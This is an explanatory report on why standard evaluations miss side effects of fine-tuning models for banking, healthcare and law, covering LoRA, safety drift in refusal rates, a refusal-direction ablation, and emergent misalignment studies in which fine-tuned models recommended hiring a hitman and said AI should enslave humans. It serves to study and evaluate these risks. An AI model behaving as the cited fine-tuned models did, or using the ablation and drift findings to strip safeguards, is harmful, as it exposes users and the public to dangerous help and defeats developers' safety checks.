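# Why standard evaluations can miss the side effects of fine-tuning in finance, healthcare and legal services

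## How specialist models are made and approved for release

A language model is a program that writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, then one of the likely ones is added to the text. The numbers that determine these probabilities are called weights, or parameters. Training adjusts the weights until the model's predictions fit a body of text. The leading models have more than a trillion weights and were trained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, a research article from the AI company Thinking Machines.

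A model that predicts text well is not necessarily fit for public use, so developers add safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and to behave acceptably in other ways. Typically, people compare pairs of answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. After this training, the model should refuse a request for help with forging a prescription, for example.

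Banks, hospitals, law firms and their suppliers can fine-tune a model that has already been through this process to make it better at a specialist task. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) defines fine-tuning as training a model further on a smaller, tailored dataset. The starting model is the model before fine-tuning (many papers say "base model"). A side effect is any change in behaviour outside the specialist task, and an organisation can approve a model without noticing one.

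### What fine-tuning does to the weights

Each fine-tuning example pairs an input with the answer the organisation wants. The training program measures how probable the model makes that answer, token by token, and shifts the weights to make it more probable. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, write the goal as a sum to maximise:

Σ₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the input, y is the wanted answer and yₜ is its t-th token. The outer sum runs over only the specialist examples. It has no term for refusing a request to launder money, so training does not protect that behaviour. Whether refusals survive depends on how much the weights that produce good banking answers overlap with those that produce refusals, and can only be determined by measurement.

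Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a great deal of memory. Hu and colleagues proposed a cheaper route, low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W₀. If v is the list of numbers entering a layer, the layer's output becomes

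h = W₀v + BAv

(In practice, a constant scales the second term.) Suppose W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. At a "rank" of 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096, so together they have about 131,000 weights, less than 1% of the number in W₀. B starts as all zeros, so BA is also zero and the model is identical to the original when training begins.

The rank sets how much the added matrices can learn. For a model of 8 billion weights with LoRA on every layer, Thinking Machines counts about 3 million trainable weights at rank 1 and 700 million at rank 256. It also found that LoRA learns as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized datasets, and a company with a few thousand examples is usually in that range.

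The model that answers customers uses the sum of W₀ and BA, so its behaviour can change even though W₀ is frozen during training and subtracting BA restores the starting model. BA multiplies every input, whether the customer has asked about overdrafts or about writing malware, so training few weights does not guarantee a small change in behaviour. Two fine-tuned models with the same task score can also differ internally. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) found in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure, so a safety result for a model made by one method may not apply to a model made by the other.

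### Customising a model without training it

An organisation can also change a model's answers by changing its input. The simplest way is to have the software place a standing set of instructions, such as "answer only questions about our products", ahead of every customer message. In another method, retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches the organisation's documents for the passages most relevant to each question and adds them to the input. The answer can then draw on today's fee schedule, for example, instead of what the model learned in training. Neither method changes the weights, so the underlying model is still the one the developer tested.

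These methods have limits, which is one reason banks go on to fine-tune. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the territory's banking regulator, ran a trial programme in which 10 banks worked on 15 uses of generative AI. HKMA's *Responsible Innovation with GenA.I. in the Banking Industry* (2025) reports that the banks generally found instructions alone too unreliable and had to combine them with retrieval or fine-tuning. Real products often use all three, so a bad answer might come from the instructions, a retrieved passage or the fine-tuned weights. To tell which side effects come from fine-tuning, a tester has to keep the instructions and documents the same and change only the model.

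### Who fine-tunes, and for what

Banking has the best-documented case. In *FinRAG-12B*, Katerenchuk, Duboue and colleagues (2026) describe a model that answers bank customers' questions from retrieved passages and cites them. They started from Gemma 3, a Google model with 12 billion weights that anyone can download, and trained it with LoRA on 98,648 examples for about $1,800. More than 40 financial institutions use the system. Several of the banks in the Hong Kong programme also used LoRA, and HKMA reports that one lost less than 3% in accuracy compared with full fine-tuning.

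A common task in healthcare is writing up consultations. Baseten, a company that sells model hosting, fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight open model as a clinical scribe in *Practical LoRA Research* (2025). In *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift* (2026), Seth, Sadhu and colleagues trained a clinical assistant on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations, a credit-risk assistant on 1,035 loan decisions, and two models on legal text. The legal models come from a laboratory that makes a repair tool for fine-tuned models, so they are weaker evidence of what law firms themselves do.

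Open models suit these users partly because the data can stay in-house, a point the trade publication PYMNTS makes about banks in *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House* (2026). A few days later, its article *Banks Hold the Data AI Labs Want, and the Upper Hand* (2026) reported a further worry, that proprietary knowledge shared with AI developers could help train future competitors. OpenAI is also retiring one of the alternatives, its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to the company's *Deprecations* list, in May 2026 the service closed to organisations that had not used it before, and it will take no new training jobs from anyone after January 6, 2027.

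### An invented example

A hypothetical bank downloads an open model with 8 billion weights that its developer has safety-trained, and fine-tunes it with LoRA on 5,000 answered customer enquiries. Each example pairs a customer's question with a staff member's reply. Customers ask, for instance, why a payment is pending, what it costs to repay a mortgage early, or how to replace a lost card. Staff have removed names and account numbers and corrected the replies that were wrong. None of the 5,000 examples contains anything harmful. The bank keeps another 500 answered enquiries out of training. It plans to put the model in its app, where customers can type whatever they like.

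### The three usual tests

The bank's obvious check is accuracy on those 500 held-out enquiries, since a model can do well on questions it trained on and badly on new ones. The Hong Kong banks typically split their data 70-20-10 or 80-10-10. The largest part trains the model, the next helps developers choose between versions, and the last stays untouched until the final evaluation. The HKMA calls that last part a proxy for real-world performance, which is fair as long as customers keep asking the same sorts of questions.

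Free-text answers are slow to mark by hand, so testers often use a judge, a language model instructed to grade another model's answers. Katerenchuk and colleagues tested a fine-tuned model and its starting model on 258 questions from three institutions, each with five retrieved passages and a human-written reference answer. One judge marked each reply from 1 to 10 against the reference. The fine-tuned model averaged 6.21 and the starting model 5.70. A different judge marked the citations out of 100, and the starting model scored higher, with 80.2 against 73.1. Katerenchuk and colleagues attributed this to the starting model citing many passages whether or not they were relevant.

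Their paper also reports a "refusal rate", the share of questions to which the model replied "I don't know", ideally because the retrieved passages did not contain the answer. Fine-tuning raised it from 4.3% to 12%, a useful gain for a bank that fears invented interest rates. The rate does not measure whether the model would help a fraudster, though a hurried reader could mistake it for a safety result. The paper reports no test with harmful requests.

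Safety benchmarks exist for that purpose. Each is a fixed set of test prompts with a fixed way of scoring the answers. HarmBench, a widely used one, consists of harmful requests, and the usual score is the refusal rate, here meaning the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Evaluators often use a guard, a classifier model that labels prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, to determine which answers count as refusals. Companies also use guards in live products to filter inputs and outputs. Seth and colleagues run seven benchmarks and average the refusal rates. They separately report over-refusal, which is how often the model declines harmless requests that merely sound alarming, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Without that separate count, a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score.

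Developers can also use human judgement. Specialists may read a sample of answers and say whether they would send them, or testers may run a red-team exercise, in which they play the attacker and try to provoke bad behaviour. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026) combined several of these methods at the British bank NatWest. Their agent, built on language models, questions customers who report fraud or disputed payments and sends each case to the right team. They tested it on simulated customers modelled on historical cases, where classification accuracy rose by 30.6%, and the bank's experts reported high satisfaction. Expert review can catch problems that no benchmark contains, but its expense keeps it short, and experts tend to concentrate on their own field, such as card disputes.

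### The case for release

An organisation that runs such tests, likes the results and releases the model is relying on an argument, even if nobody writes it down:

1. The starting model passed its developer's safety tests.
2. Training on reviewed specialist data leaves that behaviour in place.
3. The tests run on the fine-tuned model cover the situations where a change would show.
4. The scores are accurate and the samples large enough.
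5. The model in service behaves as the tested one did.

Therefore the fine-tuned model is fit for use.

The invented bank has two grounds for confidence. The first is that the developer made the model safe and training on mortgage questions did not undo that (premises 1 and 2). The second is the bank's own testing (premises 3 and 4). The case can still hold if the model loses refusals during training, provided the bank's tests would catch the loss. It fails when both grounds fail on the same behaviour, which is more likely than it looks. If the bank picks a public benchmark that the developer also used, the bank's tests will also miss any situation the developer never tried.

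Staff have read all 5,000 replies and found nothing objectionable, but the model's behaviour depends on more than what the examples contain. Premise 2 is intuitive but overlooks this. Katerenchuk and colleagues trained on their data in two ways. The model trained on public data first and bank data second said "I don't know" to 13.2% of questions. When all the data was mixed together, the figure rose to 46.5%, and the judge's mark for answer quality fell from 5.91 to 3.28. Reading the examples could not have revealed this difference. It can also miss damage to safety training, since Henderson and colleagues found that even harmless data can weaken refusals.

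If it is doubtful that a modified model inherits the original's behaviour, somebody has to test the modified model itself. Seth and colleagues argue that the organisation that did the fine-tuning is usually best placed to do so, because the change is in its copy of the model and not in the one the developer released. Legal responsibility for the modified model is a separate matter. Good coverage requires tests that include the things a bank's customers might type that could expose a change. Accuracy and sample size matter even where coverage is good. On 258 questions, the rise in "I don't know" replies from 4.3% to 12% is roughly 20 answers, so a judge that misread a handful of them would visibly change the result.

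Premise 5 matters because the model that customers use often differs slightly from the one that came out of training. Katerenchuk and colleagues made their model cheaper to run by storing its weights at lower precision, which shrank it from 24 gigabytes to 8.4. They then checked citation quality, which kept over 99% of its earlier level. The invented bank would need to check refusals in the same way, and repeat the check whenever it changed the instructions or documents that go in with each question.

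## Loss of safeguards after training on harmless data

The bank's 5,000 examples contain nothing about malware or forged documents, so it is natural to assume that training on them leaves the model's answers on those subjects alone. That is premise 2. Researchers test it by measuring safety drift, the change in a model's measured safety after fine-tuning. If S is a safety score, such as the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests, then

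drift = S(fine-tuned model) − S(starting model)

with the same prompts, settings and scoring for both. A negative figure means that safeguards have weakened. Drift can also be positive, and its sign can depend on which test supplies S.

Henderson and colleagues summarise the finding that training on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. It comes from experiments by Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-Chat.

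### Gains on some tests and losses on others

Those experiments showed that drift can happen. *Safety Drift After Fine-Tuning* (Khan, Winecoff and colleagues, 2026) analysed 100 models to find out what usually happens to specialist models. Some were medical and legal models already in wide use. The others were open models and versions of them fine-tuned under controlled conditions. The models in wide use show what organisations deploy, but their makers used different data and methods, so it is hard to say what caused a change. The controlled comparisons address this because fine-tuning is the only difference between the models, although the fine-tuned versions are not real products.

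Khan and colleagues ran both general safety benchmarks and benchmarks for the specialist fields. The changes were large, and the same model often improved on some tests and got worse on others. A bank could conclude from one benchmark that fine-tuning had made its model safer, when another would have led it to the opposite conclusion. Khan and colleagues therefore argue that it is inadequate to approve a fine-tuned model based on tests of the starting model, and that the fine-tuned model needs its own evaluation in the setting where people will use it.

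Benchmarks can disagree because they contain different kinds of harmful request, some direct and others disguised. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights on medical data. They report that it refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but 22.1% of those in AdvBench, another collection of harmful requests, so either result alone would have given a poor idea of how the model responds to such requests.

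### How far refusal rates fell

Seth and colleagues also measured drift systematically. They used LoRA to fine-tune four open models, with between 3.2 and 8 billion weights, in a single pass through harmless data on up to five subjects. This produced 16 fine-tuned models. The table shows each starting model's refusal rate, averaged over seven benchmarks, and the change in percentage points after training. The "general" column is for Dolly, a broad collection of instructions and answers.

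| Starting model | Refusal rate before | Maths | Code | General | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama 3.2, 3.2 billion | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma 3, 4.3 billion | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Fifteen of the 16 fine-tuned models refused harmful requests less often than before, and the other showed no change. The size of the drop varied widely. Training on maths never lowered the refusal rate by more than 5.6 percentage points. Training on code barely lowered Qwen3's rate but cut the smaller Llama's from 78.1% to 13.6%. One model's result is also a poor guide to another's, since the larger Llama's rate fell more than the smaller one's after training on medical data and less after training on legal data.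 Each figure comes from a single training run with one fixed recipe, so small differences between results mean little. Longer training or a different LoRA rank could also change all the results.

A task test would reveal little of the loss of safeguards in the clinical assistant that Seth and colleagues trained. The assistant scored 50.6% on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, compared with 52.5% for its starting model. But its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to answer questions such as how to synthesise illegal drugs. Not every lost refusal led to harmful help, however. When the testers asked how a nurse could take controlled drugs from a dispensing cabinet without leaving a record, the model neither refused nor gave any useful help, but repeated a stock sentence about regulatory requirements.

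Seth and colleagues' credit-risk assistant lost safeguards that general benchmarks barely test. After fine-tuning, its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell by only 4 points, from 91.5% to 87.5%, while its decision-quality score rose from 0.341 to 0.524. But on adversarial prompts about fair lending, its refusal rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that leaked a justification based on a protected attribute, such as sex or religion, rose from 66.7% to 95.8%.

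Seth and colleagues overstate the loss of refusals by describing it as a collapse. The percentages are consistent with a set of 24 prompts. If that was the number, refusals fell from two to zero, and biased answers rose from 16 to 23. The biased answers are more worrying. They also suggest a problem with premise 1, since the starting model gave biased justifications two-thirds of the time before any training on loan decisions.

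### Customer-service messages, with and without personal data

Choudhari and Singh's *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning* describes the experiment closest to the invented bank's plan. The researchers fine-tuned open chat models of up to 8 billion weights on 5,000 real pairs of messages from a booking-support service. One version of the data included customers' personal details, and another left them out. A third included the details but swapped the roles of the two speakers, which the researchers hoped would reduce leaks.

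They then tested the models with adversarial prompts from SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark. Clear, high-quality refusals fell from 42.6% before fine-tuning to single digits after it, averaged across models. The damage was worst in models trained on data containing personal details, which also gave harmful answers containing personal details at double-digit rates. Swapping the roles reduced the leaks somewhat but did not reliably restore the refusals.

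Choudhari and Singh also asked the models philosophical questions, because customers do not always stay on topic. The fine-tuned models often returned to the subject of bookings, and those trained on personal details sometimes disclosed those details in replies where they were irrelevant.

The hypothetical bank has removed names and account numbers from its examples. Choudhari and Singh regard this as a safety measure as well as a legal requirement, and their results support them. But refusals also fell in models trained on the cleaned data, so the bank cannot rely on this cleaning to preserve its model's safeguards. These small models gave a strong refusal only 42.6% of the time before fine-tuning, and a model with firmer safety training might behave differently.

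### Cases where little changed or safety improved

Some medical models have become safer than their starting models, at least on one demanding test. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026), each tested model controls a simulated hospital robot. The model receives a description of a patient's room, a list of 11 actions the robot can take, and one of 270 harmful instructions, such as to ignore an emergency alarm or give one patient another's medication. It can refuse or return a plan. A judge model then checks the response against the American Medical Association's principles of medical ethics. The violation rate is the share of responses that breach at least one principle.

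Nakao and Takemoto compared 14 medical models with their general-purpose counterparts. Seven of the medical models had lower violation rates. The average difference was 3.4 points in favour of the medical models, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.451). The UltraMedical models, built on Llama, were consistently safer than their counterparts, while Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and the Aloe models were less safe. Google's MedGemma was less safe than its counterpart at 4 billion weights but safer at 27 billion.

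This does not establish that medical training is neutral, because every Llama model in the study had a violation rate above 60%, which left models built on Llama more room to improve than to deteriorate. Each medical model also came from a developer with its own data and methods, so the comparison cannot show which of the UltraMedical developers' choices helped.

*Trustworthiness Costs of Domain Adaptation in Small Language Models* (Paramkusham, 2026) kept the method constant and found modest losses. The study covers three models with 1.1 to 2.6 billion weights and uses public datasets from healthcare, law and finance. Its 216 runs combine four training methods, clean and deliberately corrupted data, and three random seeds (the starting numbers that fix chance events in training). The safety test gave each model 200 harmful requests from HarmBench and counted the answers that contained no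 refusal.

After ordinary LoRA training, the two models that had effective safety training failed to refuse a larger share of harmful requests in 11 of 12 combinations. The average rise was 3.3 percentage points. The largest was for Gemma 2 after healthcare training, from 1.5% to 11.8%, or from 3 requests in 200 to about 24. Although that is a rise of only 10.3 percentage points, the model failed to refuse nearly eight times as many harmful requests. The third model, TinyLlama, refused none of the 200 requests even before training, so the test could not detect any loss.

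Paramkusham also measured truthfulness, using a benchmark of questions that models often answer fluently but falsely. Gemma 2 started at 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1 and lost about 0.06 to 0.07, more than a tenth of its score, after training on clean healthcare or finance data. Llama 3.2 gained about 0.02 after legal or finance training. So the same training run can make a model more truthful and slightly less likely to refuse.

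An earlier version of the study had reported that a Llama model failed to refuse 70% of harmful requests after legal training. The true figure was 10%. The scoring program had missed many refusals because it searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe, and the model used curly ones.

Pandey, Simko and colleagues also found little change in *Accidental Vulnerability*. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on several datasets, including one of 500 legal questions and answers, then attacked each model using automated searches for wordings likely to get past refusals. The attacks succeeded 18.8% of the time on the starting model and 21.7% after legal training. Training on openly harmful data raised the rate to 42.5% with one dataset and 61.7% with another. The researchers saw little sign of emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow training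 on flawed examples. General ability also barely changed. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, the legal model scored 68.06 and the starting model 68.01.

Seth and colleagues also trained the same Llama model on legal text with LoRA, and saw refusals fall by 28.4 points. The two results are compatible because Pandey and colleagues counted successful attacks, while Seth and colleagues counted refusals. Pandey and colleagues also stopped training as soon as the model's prediction error reached a set level, which may have limited the damage. A buyer can therefore learn almost nothing about a model's safety from a description like "a Llama model fine-tuned on legal data". In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser and colleagues (2025) deliberately varied seemingly trivial details of the fine-tuning set-up and found that even these can change the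 result.

Safety drift is therefore common but neither uniform nor inevitable. Premise 2 may well be true of a particular model, but an organisation cannot assume that it is, and harmless training data are weak evidence for it.

A model can also keep refusing harmful requests while losing other safeguards. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues studied whether models still judge correctly which information belongs in which setting after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned six models on five harmless datasets. Afterwards, models passed personal information to software tools that should not have received it, and carried details from one context into another where they did not belong. Training on emotional conversations or training a model to be more helpful could cause this. Scores on standard safety and ability tests stayed high. For a bank, the equivalent might be an assistant that learns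 of a customer's divorce in one chat and mentions it in a letter about a joint account, an error that counting refused requests would not detect.

### Why harmless examples can weaken refusals

Staff who review training data look for bad content, so they are unlikely to object that every example is a question followed by a direct answer, but this format may be part of the problem. Paramkusham cites work by Qi and colleagues, which found that safety training is often "shallow", meaning its effect is concentrated in the first few tokens of the answer. An answer that opens with an apology usually goes on to refuse, and one that opens with "First, you need to" usually goes on to help. Safety training can work largely by making the apology more likely, and training on the bank's direct answers makes it less likely.

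The effect could be much larger for harmful requests than for banking questions. Suppose, for illustration, that the starting model opens with a direct answer to 99% of banking questions and 5% of harmful requests, and that training multiplies the odds of a direct answer by 20 in both cases. The rates would then rise to about 99.95% for banking questions and 51% for harmful requests.

- For banking questions, the odds go from 99 to 1 to 1,980 to 1. The share of direct answers rises from 99% to 99.95%, and nobody notices.
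- For harmful requests, the odds go from 1 to 19 to 20 to 19. The share rises from 5% to 51%.

Real training would not affect banking and malware requests equally. How far the effect spreads from banking to malware depends on what the two have in common inside the model, and there are several proposals for what that is.

#### A small part of the weights

Training can change a weight matrix in a very large number of independent directions. Seth and colleagues summarise research which found that safety is concentrated in a few of them. Training on an ordinary task changes the weights broadly and can overwrite those few directions. Because they make up so little of the model, this can severely damage safety while leaving the model's general knowledge and fluency mostly intact.

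A related finding concerns the numbers that a model computes as it reads a request. Each layer passes a long list of numbers, h, to the next. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that one direction in this list, r, largely determines whether the model refuses. A researcher can test this by removing the part of h that lies along r:

h′ = h − (r · h) r

Here r has length 1, and r · h measures how strongly the request has activated the refusal direction. In a demonstration by Seth and colleagues, a Qwen model with half a billion weights refused all four harmful requests it was given, but refused none after the direction was removed. With only four prompts and such a small model, this is more an illustration than a measurement, but it does show that refusal can depend on a single direction. Research cited by Seth and colleagues also finds that damage to this direction during fine-tuning correlates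 with the loss of safety.

#### Gradual movement during training

If training only nudges the weights a little at each step, how does it do so much damage? One answer is that the nudges add up. Let u be a direction in which refusals weaken, and let Δₜ be the change in the weights at step t. After T steps, the total movement along u is

u · Δ₁ + u · Δ₂ + … + u · Δ_T

One pass through 5,000 examples in batches of 16 takes about 300 steps. If each step moved the weights one unit along u, forwards or backwards at random, most of the movement would cancel out and the weights would typically end up about 17 units from the start. If the steps instead tended slightly forwards, by 0.2 units on average, they would add up to about 60 units. The total movement could therefore matter even if no single example was dangerous or looked dangerous.

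Pandey and colleagues report mixed evidence on this. They saved their models every 50 steps and found that the LoRA weights followed smooth, nearly straight paths, with a different path for each dataset. This fits the idea that small changes accumulate in a consistent direction. But the success rate of attacks rose and fell between saved models with no consistent trend, so safety did not decline steadily as the weights moved. Two versions of the same model saved an hour apart may therefore need separate safety tests.

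#### Properties of the data

If some harmless examples do more damage than others, an organisation might be able to find and remove them, perhaps by their format. Fraser and colleagues report a finding by He and colleagues (2024) that lists, bullet points and mathematical formats do the most damage. This would be a problem for a bank, since staff often answer customers in numbered steps. It is also hard to reconcile with the results of Seth and colleagues, in which maths was the least harmful of the five subjects for three of the four models. Format may matter only for some models or some kinds of maths example, but for now a bank would be unwise to rely on a rule about formatting.

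Pandey and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often after training on datasets with more toxic language, longer answers, less varied vocabulary in the answers and more varied vocabulary in the prompts. However, they had only six datasets, and the two that were harmful by design could easily produce such correlations by themselves. The finding is therefore little help in judging which of two harmless datasets is safer.

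*Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2025) examines how similar the fine-tuning data are to the data the developer used earlier for safety training. A bank can rarely check this because it seldom has the developer's safety-training data.

In part of the study, Paramkusham tried to preserve safety by training on answers that people had preferred in a well-known collection of human ratings, but most of these were helpful answers and few were refusals. When Gemma 2 was trained on them alone, the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse rose from 1.5% to 24.5%, a bigger rise than any of the specialist datasets caused with ordinary LoRA training. Deliberately adding misleading statements to the specialist data had no consistent effect on refusals. For this safeguard, at least, whether the examples include any refusals may matter more than whether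 they are correct.

### Whether safety and ability can be separated in the weights

If safety occupies a few directions of its own, the training program could protect it by removing the part of each update that lies along those directions before applying it. With P as the projection onto those directions, the update Δ would become Δ − PΔ. The model would keep learning about mortgages and still refuse the requests it refused before. Several repair methods use a version of this idea.

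Removing the safety-related directions from a fine-tuning update works only if the model does not need those directions to learn about mortgages. Ponkshe and colleagues (2025) dispute this because they found that safety and ability are not linearly separable in the weights, so no set of directions contains one without the other. If so, removing the safety-related directions would also remove some of what the model needs for its task, and leaving them in would risk weakening its refusals.

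The experiments described above can support either side. When Paramkusham added a separately trained set of "safety" weights to fine-tuned versions of Gemma 2, truthfulness fell by a further 0.04, as one would expect if the two overlap. A full-strength correction meant to restore safety to Seth and colleagues' clinical assistant did more damage, cutting its refusal rate to 13.5% and its medical score to 20.7%. But a weaker, more selective correction recovered about half of the refusals lost on HarmBench and raised the medical score slightly, to 53.1%, which would be hard to explain if the overlap were complete.

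Even if a single direction controls whether a model refuses, as the work on refusal directions suggests, the model could use a much larger set of weights to recognise that a request is harmful. Those weights would also have to encode enough knowledge of chemistry or banking to tell, for example, a fraudster's question from a customer's. Training on customer enquiries could then impair this recognition without changing the refusal direction, and a method that protected only that direction would not prevent the damage.

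None of these explanations is yet precise enough for the bank to predict, from a given starting model and 5,000 customer enquiries, how many requests the model would stop refusing after training. The bank would have to train the model and count how many it no longer refuses.

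## Broad misbehaviour learned from flawed specialist data

In experiments, models trained on flawed answers in one narrow subject have gone on to give harmful or deceptive answers in many others. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. If staff at the invented bank missed some of the wrong replies when making corrections, its model might repeat those mistakes when customers ask about the same products. It might also give bad advice about medicines or kitchen fires, which the bank would not expect.

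Fine-tuning can make a model stop refusing harmful requests, such as a request for a forged payslip. It can also cause emergent misalignment, in which the model gives harmful answers to innocent questions. Either problem can occur without the other. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, found that models fine-tuned on insecure code usually still refused openly harmful requests, while models fine-tuned to comply with such requests did not misbehave more broadly. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained a model on risky financial advice until it gave harmful answers to innocent questions. When they tested it on StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, they saw no strong sign of a problem. A bank that measured only refusals could therefore approve such a model.

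### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues first reported the effect in February 2025, and *Nature* published their fuller account in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw and no warning to the user about it. After training, the model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests, as expected.

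The researchers then asked the fine-tuned model eight open questions unrelated to programming. In these, the user is bored, wants to make money quickly, has had enough of a husband, or asks what the model would do as ruler of the world. The model suggested that the bored user try expired medicines and that the unhappy spouse hire a hitman. It also said that AI should enslave humans. A judge model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for harm, and a similar judge filtered out answers that made no sense. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time and the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

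Three comparisons help to identify the cause. Models trained in a very similar way on secure code did not become misaligned, so training on code is not enough to cause the problem. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did not become misaligned either. In the third comparison, the researchers kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable code, for example to use in teaching. These models learned to write the same flawed programs but did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues infer that the apparent intent behind an answer matters as well as its content. Secretly adding a security flaw to someone's program harms them in a way that giving one to a teacher who asked for it does not. In a bank's data, a reply that conceals a fee from a customer would be closer to the original experiment than to the teaching version.

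Flawed data can cause broad misbehaviour even if it contains no advice. In another experiment, the researchers told a model to be evil and had it continue lists of numbers. They removed the instruction and fine-tuned GPT-4o on the resulting 14,927 sequences, which often included numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, most often when the test question was laid out like the training examples. The rate of misaligned answers was zero or close to it when the numbers came from a model that had no such instruction or was told to be helpful.

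### Bad advice about health, money and sport

Few banks or hospitals will train a model on insecure code. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) built datasets more like theirs, in which ordinary questions receive bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. In one example, a parent asks what to do about a child who has swallowed a cleaning product, and the answer recommends vinegar if the product was bleach. In another, the answer tells a kayaker that a helmet and life jacket are not strictly necessary in white water.

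These datasets had a stronger effect than insecure code. Qwen models with 32 billion weights trained on them gave misaligned answers to the open questions between 18% and 39% of the time, compared with 6% for a coding version trained on insecure code. Less than 1% of the answers from the models trained on bad advice were incoherent, compared with a third of those from the model trained on insecure code. The misbehaviour also extended beyond the subjects of the training data. For example, 90% of the misaligned answers from the sports model were not about sport.

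The effect needs very little trainable capacity. Turner, Soligo and colleagues added a rank-1 LoRA to a single weight matrix in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time after training on the sports data, 16% after the medical data and 21.5% after the financial data. Using a small LoRA to keep changes modest would therefore not protect an organisation from this effect.

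Bad advice may do more damage than bad code partly because of its format. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, rewrote the medical examples as programming tasks with the same content, and the insecure-code examples as requests for advice. Changing the format reduced the rate of misaligned answers in every model and dataset they tested, by 52.5% on average. This included the change from code to advice, so the advice format is not always the more harmful one. But the medical data did the most damage in its original format, a question from a member of the public followed by a paragraph of advice, and the bank's 5,000 examples use that same format.

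### Why the misbehaviour spreads

A model trained only on bad medical answers could learn to give bad advice on every subject or only on medicine. Both rules fit the training examples equally well, because the examples include no other subject.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) compared the changes inside the model that correspond to the general and narrow rules, and found that training favours the general one. The general solution had a lower loss (prediction error on the training examples) and was more efficient. It was also more stable, because disturbing it increased the loss less. Training probably favours it because the narrow rule must also encode the subject of the question, which plausibly requires extra changes to the weights that do not reduce the loss. The general solution also had more influence on the model's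 predictions for text like its original training data, which suggests that fine-tuning strengthens something already in the model.

The narrow rule can be learned if training penalises changes elsewhere. Soligo and colleagues did this by adding a second term to the loss:

total loss = E + λD

E is the prediction error on the flawed examples. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the starting model's. λ is the weight given to D. When measured on questions outside medicine, D is large for the general rule and small for the narrow one. In principle, a bank could use such a term to protect behaviour that its training examples do not cover, but it would have to choose the questions on which to measure D.

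Researchers disagree about what spreads. Soligo and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on different flawed datasets developed much the same internal direction for misalignment. OpenAI researchers, whose work Betley and colleagues summarise, identified a "toxic persona" feature that becomes more active after training on insecure code, as though the model were playing a villain. Li and colleagues reject both as general explanations. In Olmo, an open model, they found that the directions produced by medical and financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those produced by medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%.

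Li and colleagues propose instead that misbehaviour spreads to questions that resemble the training data from the starting model's point of view. They measured this with the lists of numbers that the starting model computes as it reads a text. If h is the list for a test question and c is the average list for the training questions, the distance between them is

d = 1 − (h · c) / (|h| |c|)

The researchers computed this distance for 822 questions that real users had put to chatbots, in 12 combinations of model and dataset. The fine-tuned models' answers tended to be more harmful when the distance was smaller, with an average correlation of −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. When the researchers instead instructed four starting models to be evil, the average correlation was −0.08. A model playing a villain would be expected to misbehave regardless of distance, so the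 much stronger correlation in the fine-tuned models counts against the persona account.

The correlation looks stronger than it would for individual answers because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions. They also reported the layer that gave the best result for each model. The finding is still useful to a bank, which can compute the distance before any training. It also narrows the disagreement, since the shared direction is reasonably consistent across datasets of advice, which are most like a bank's or hospital's.

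### How much flawed data it takes

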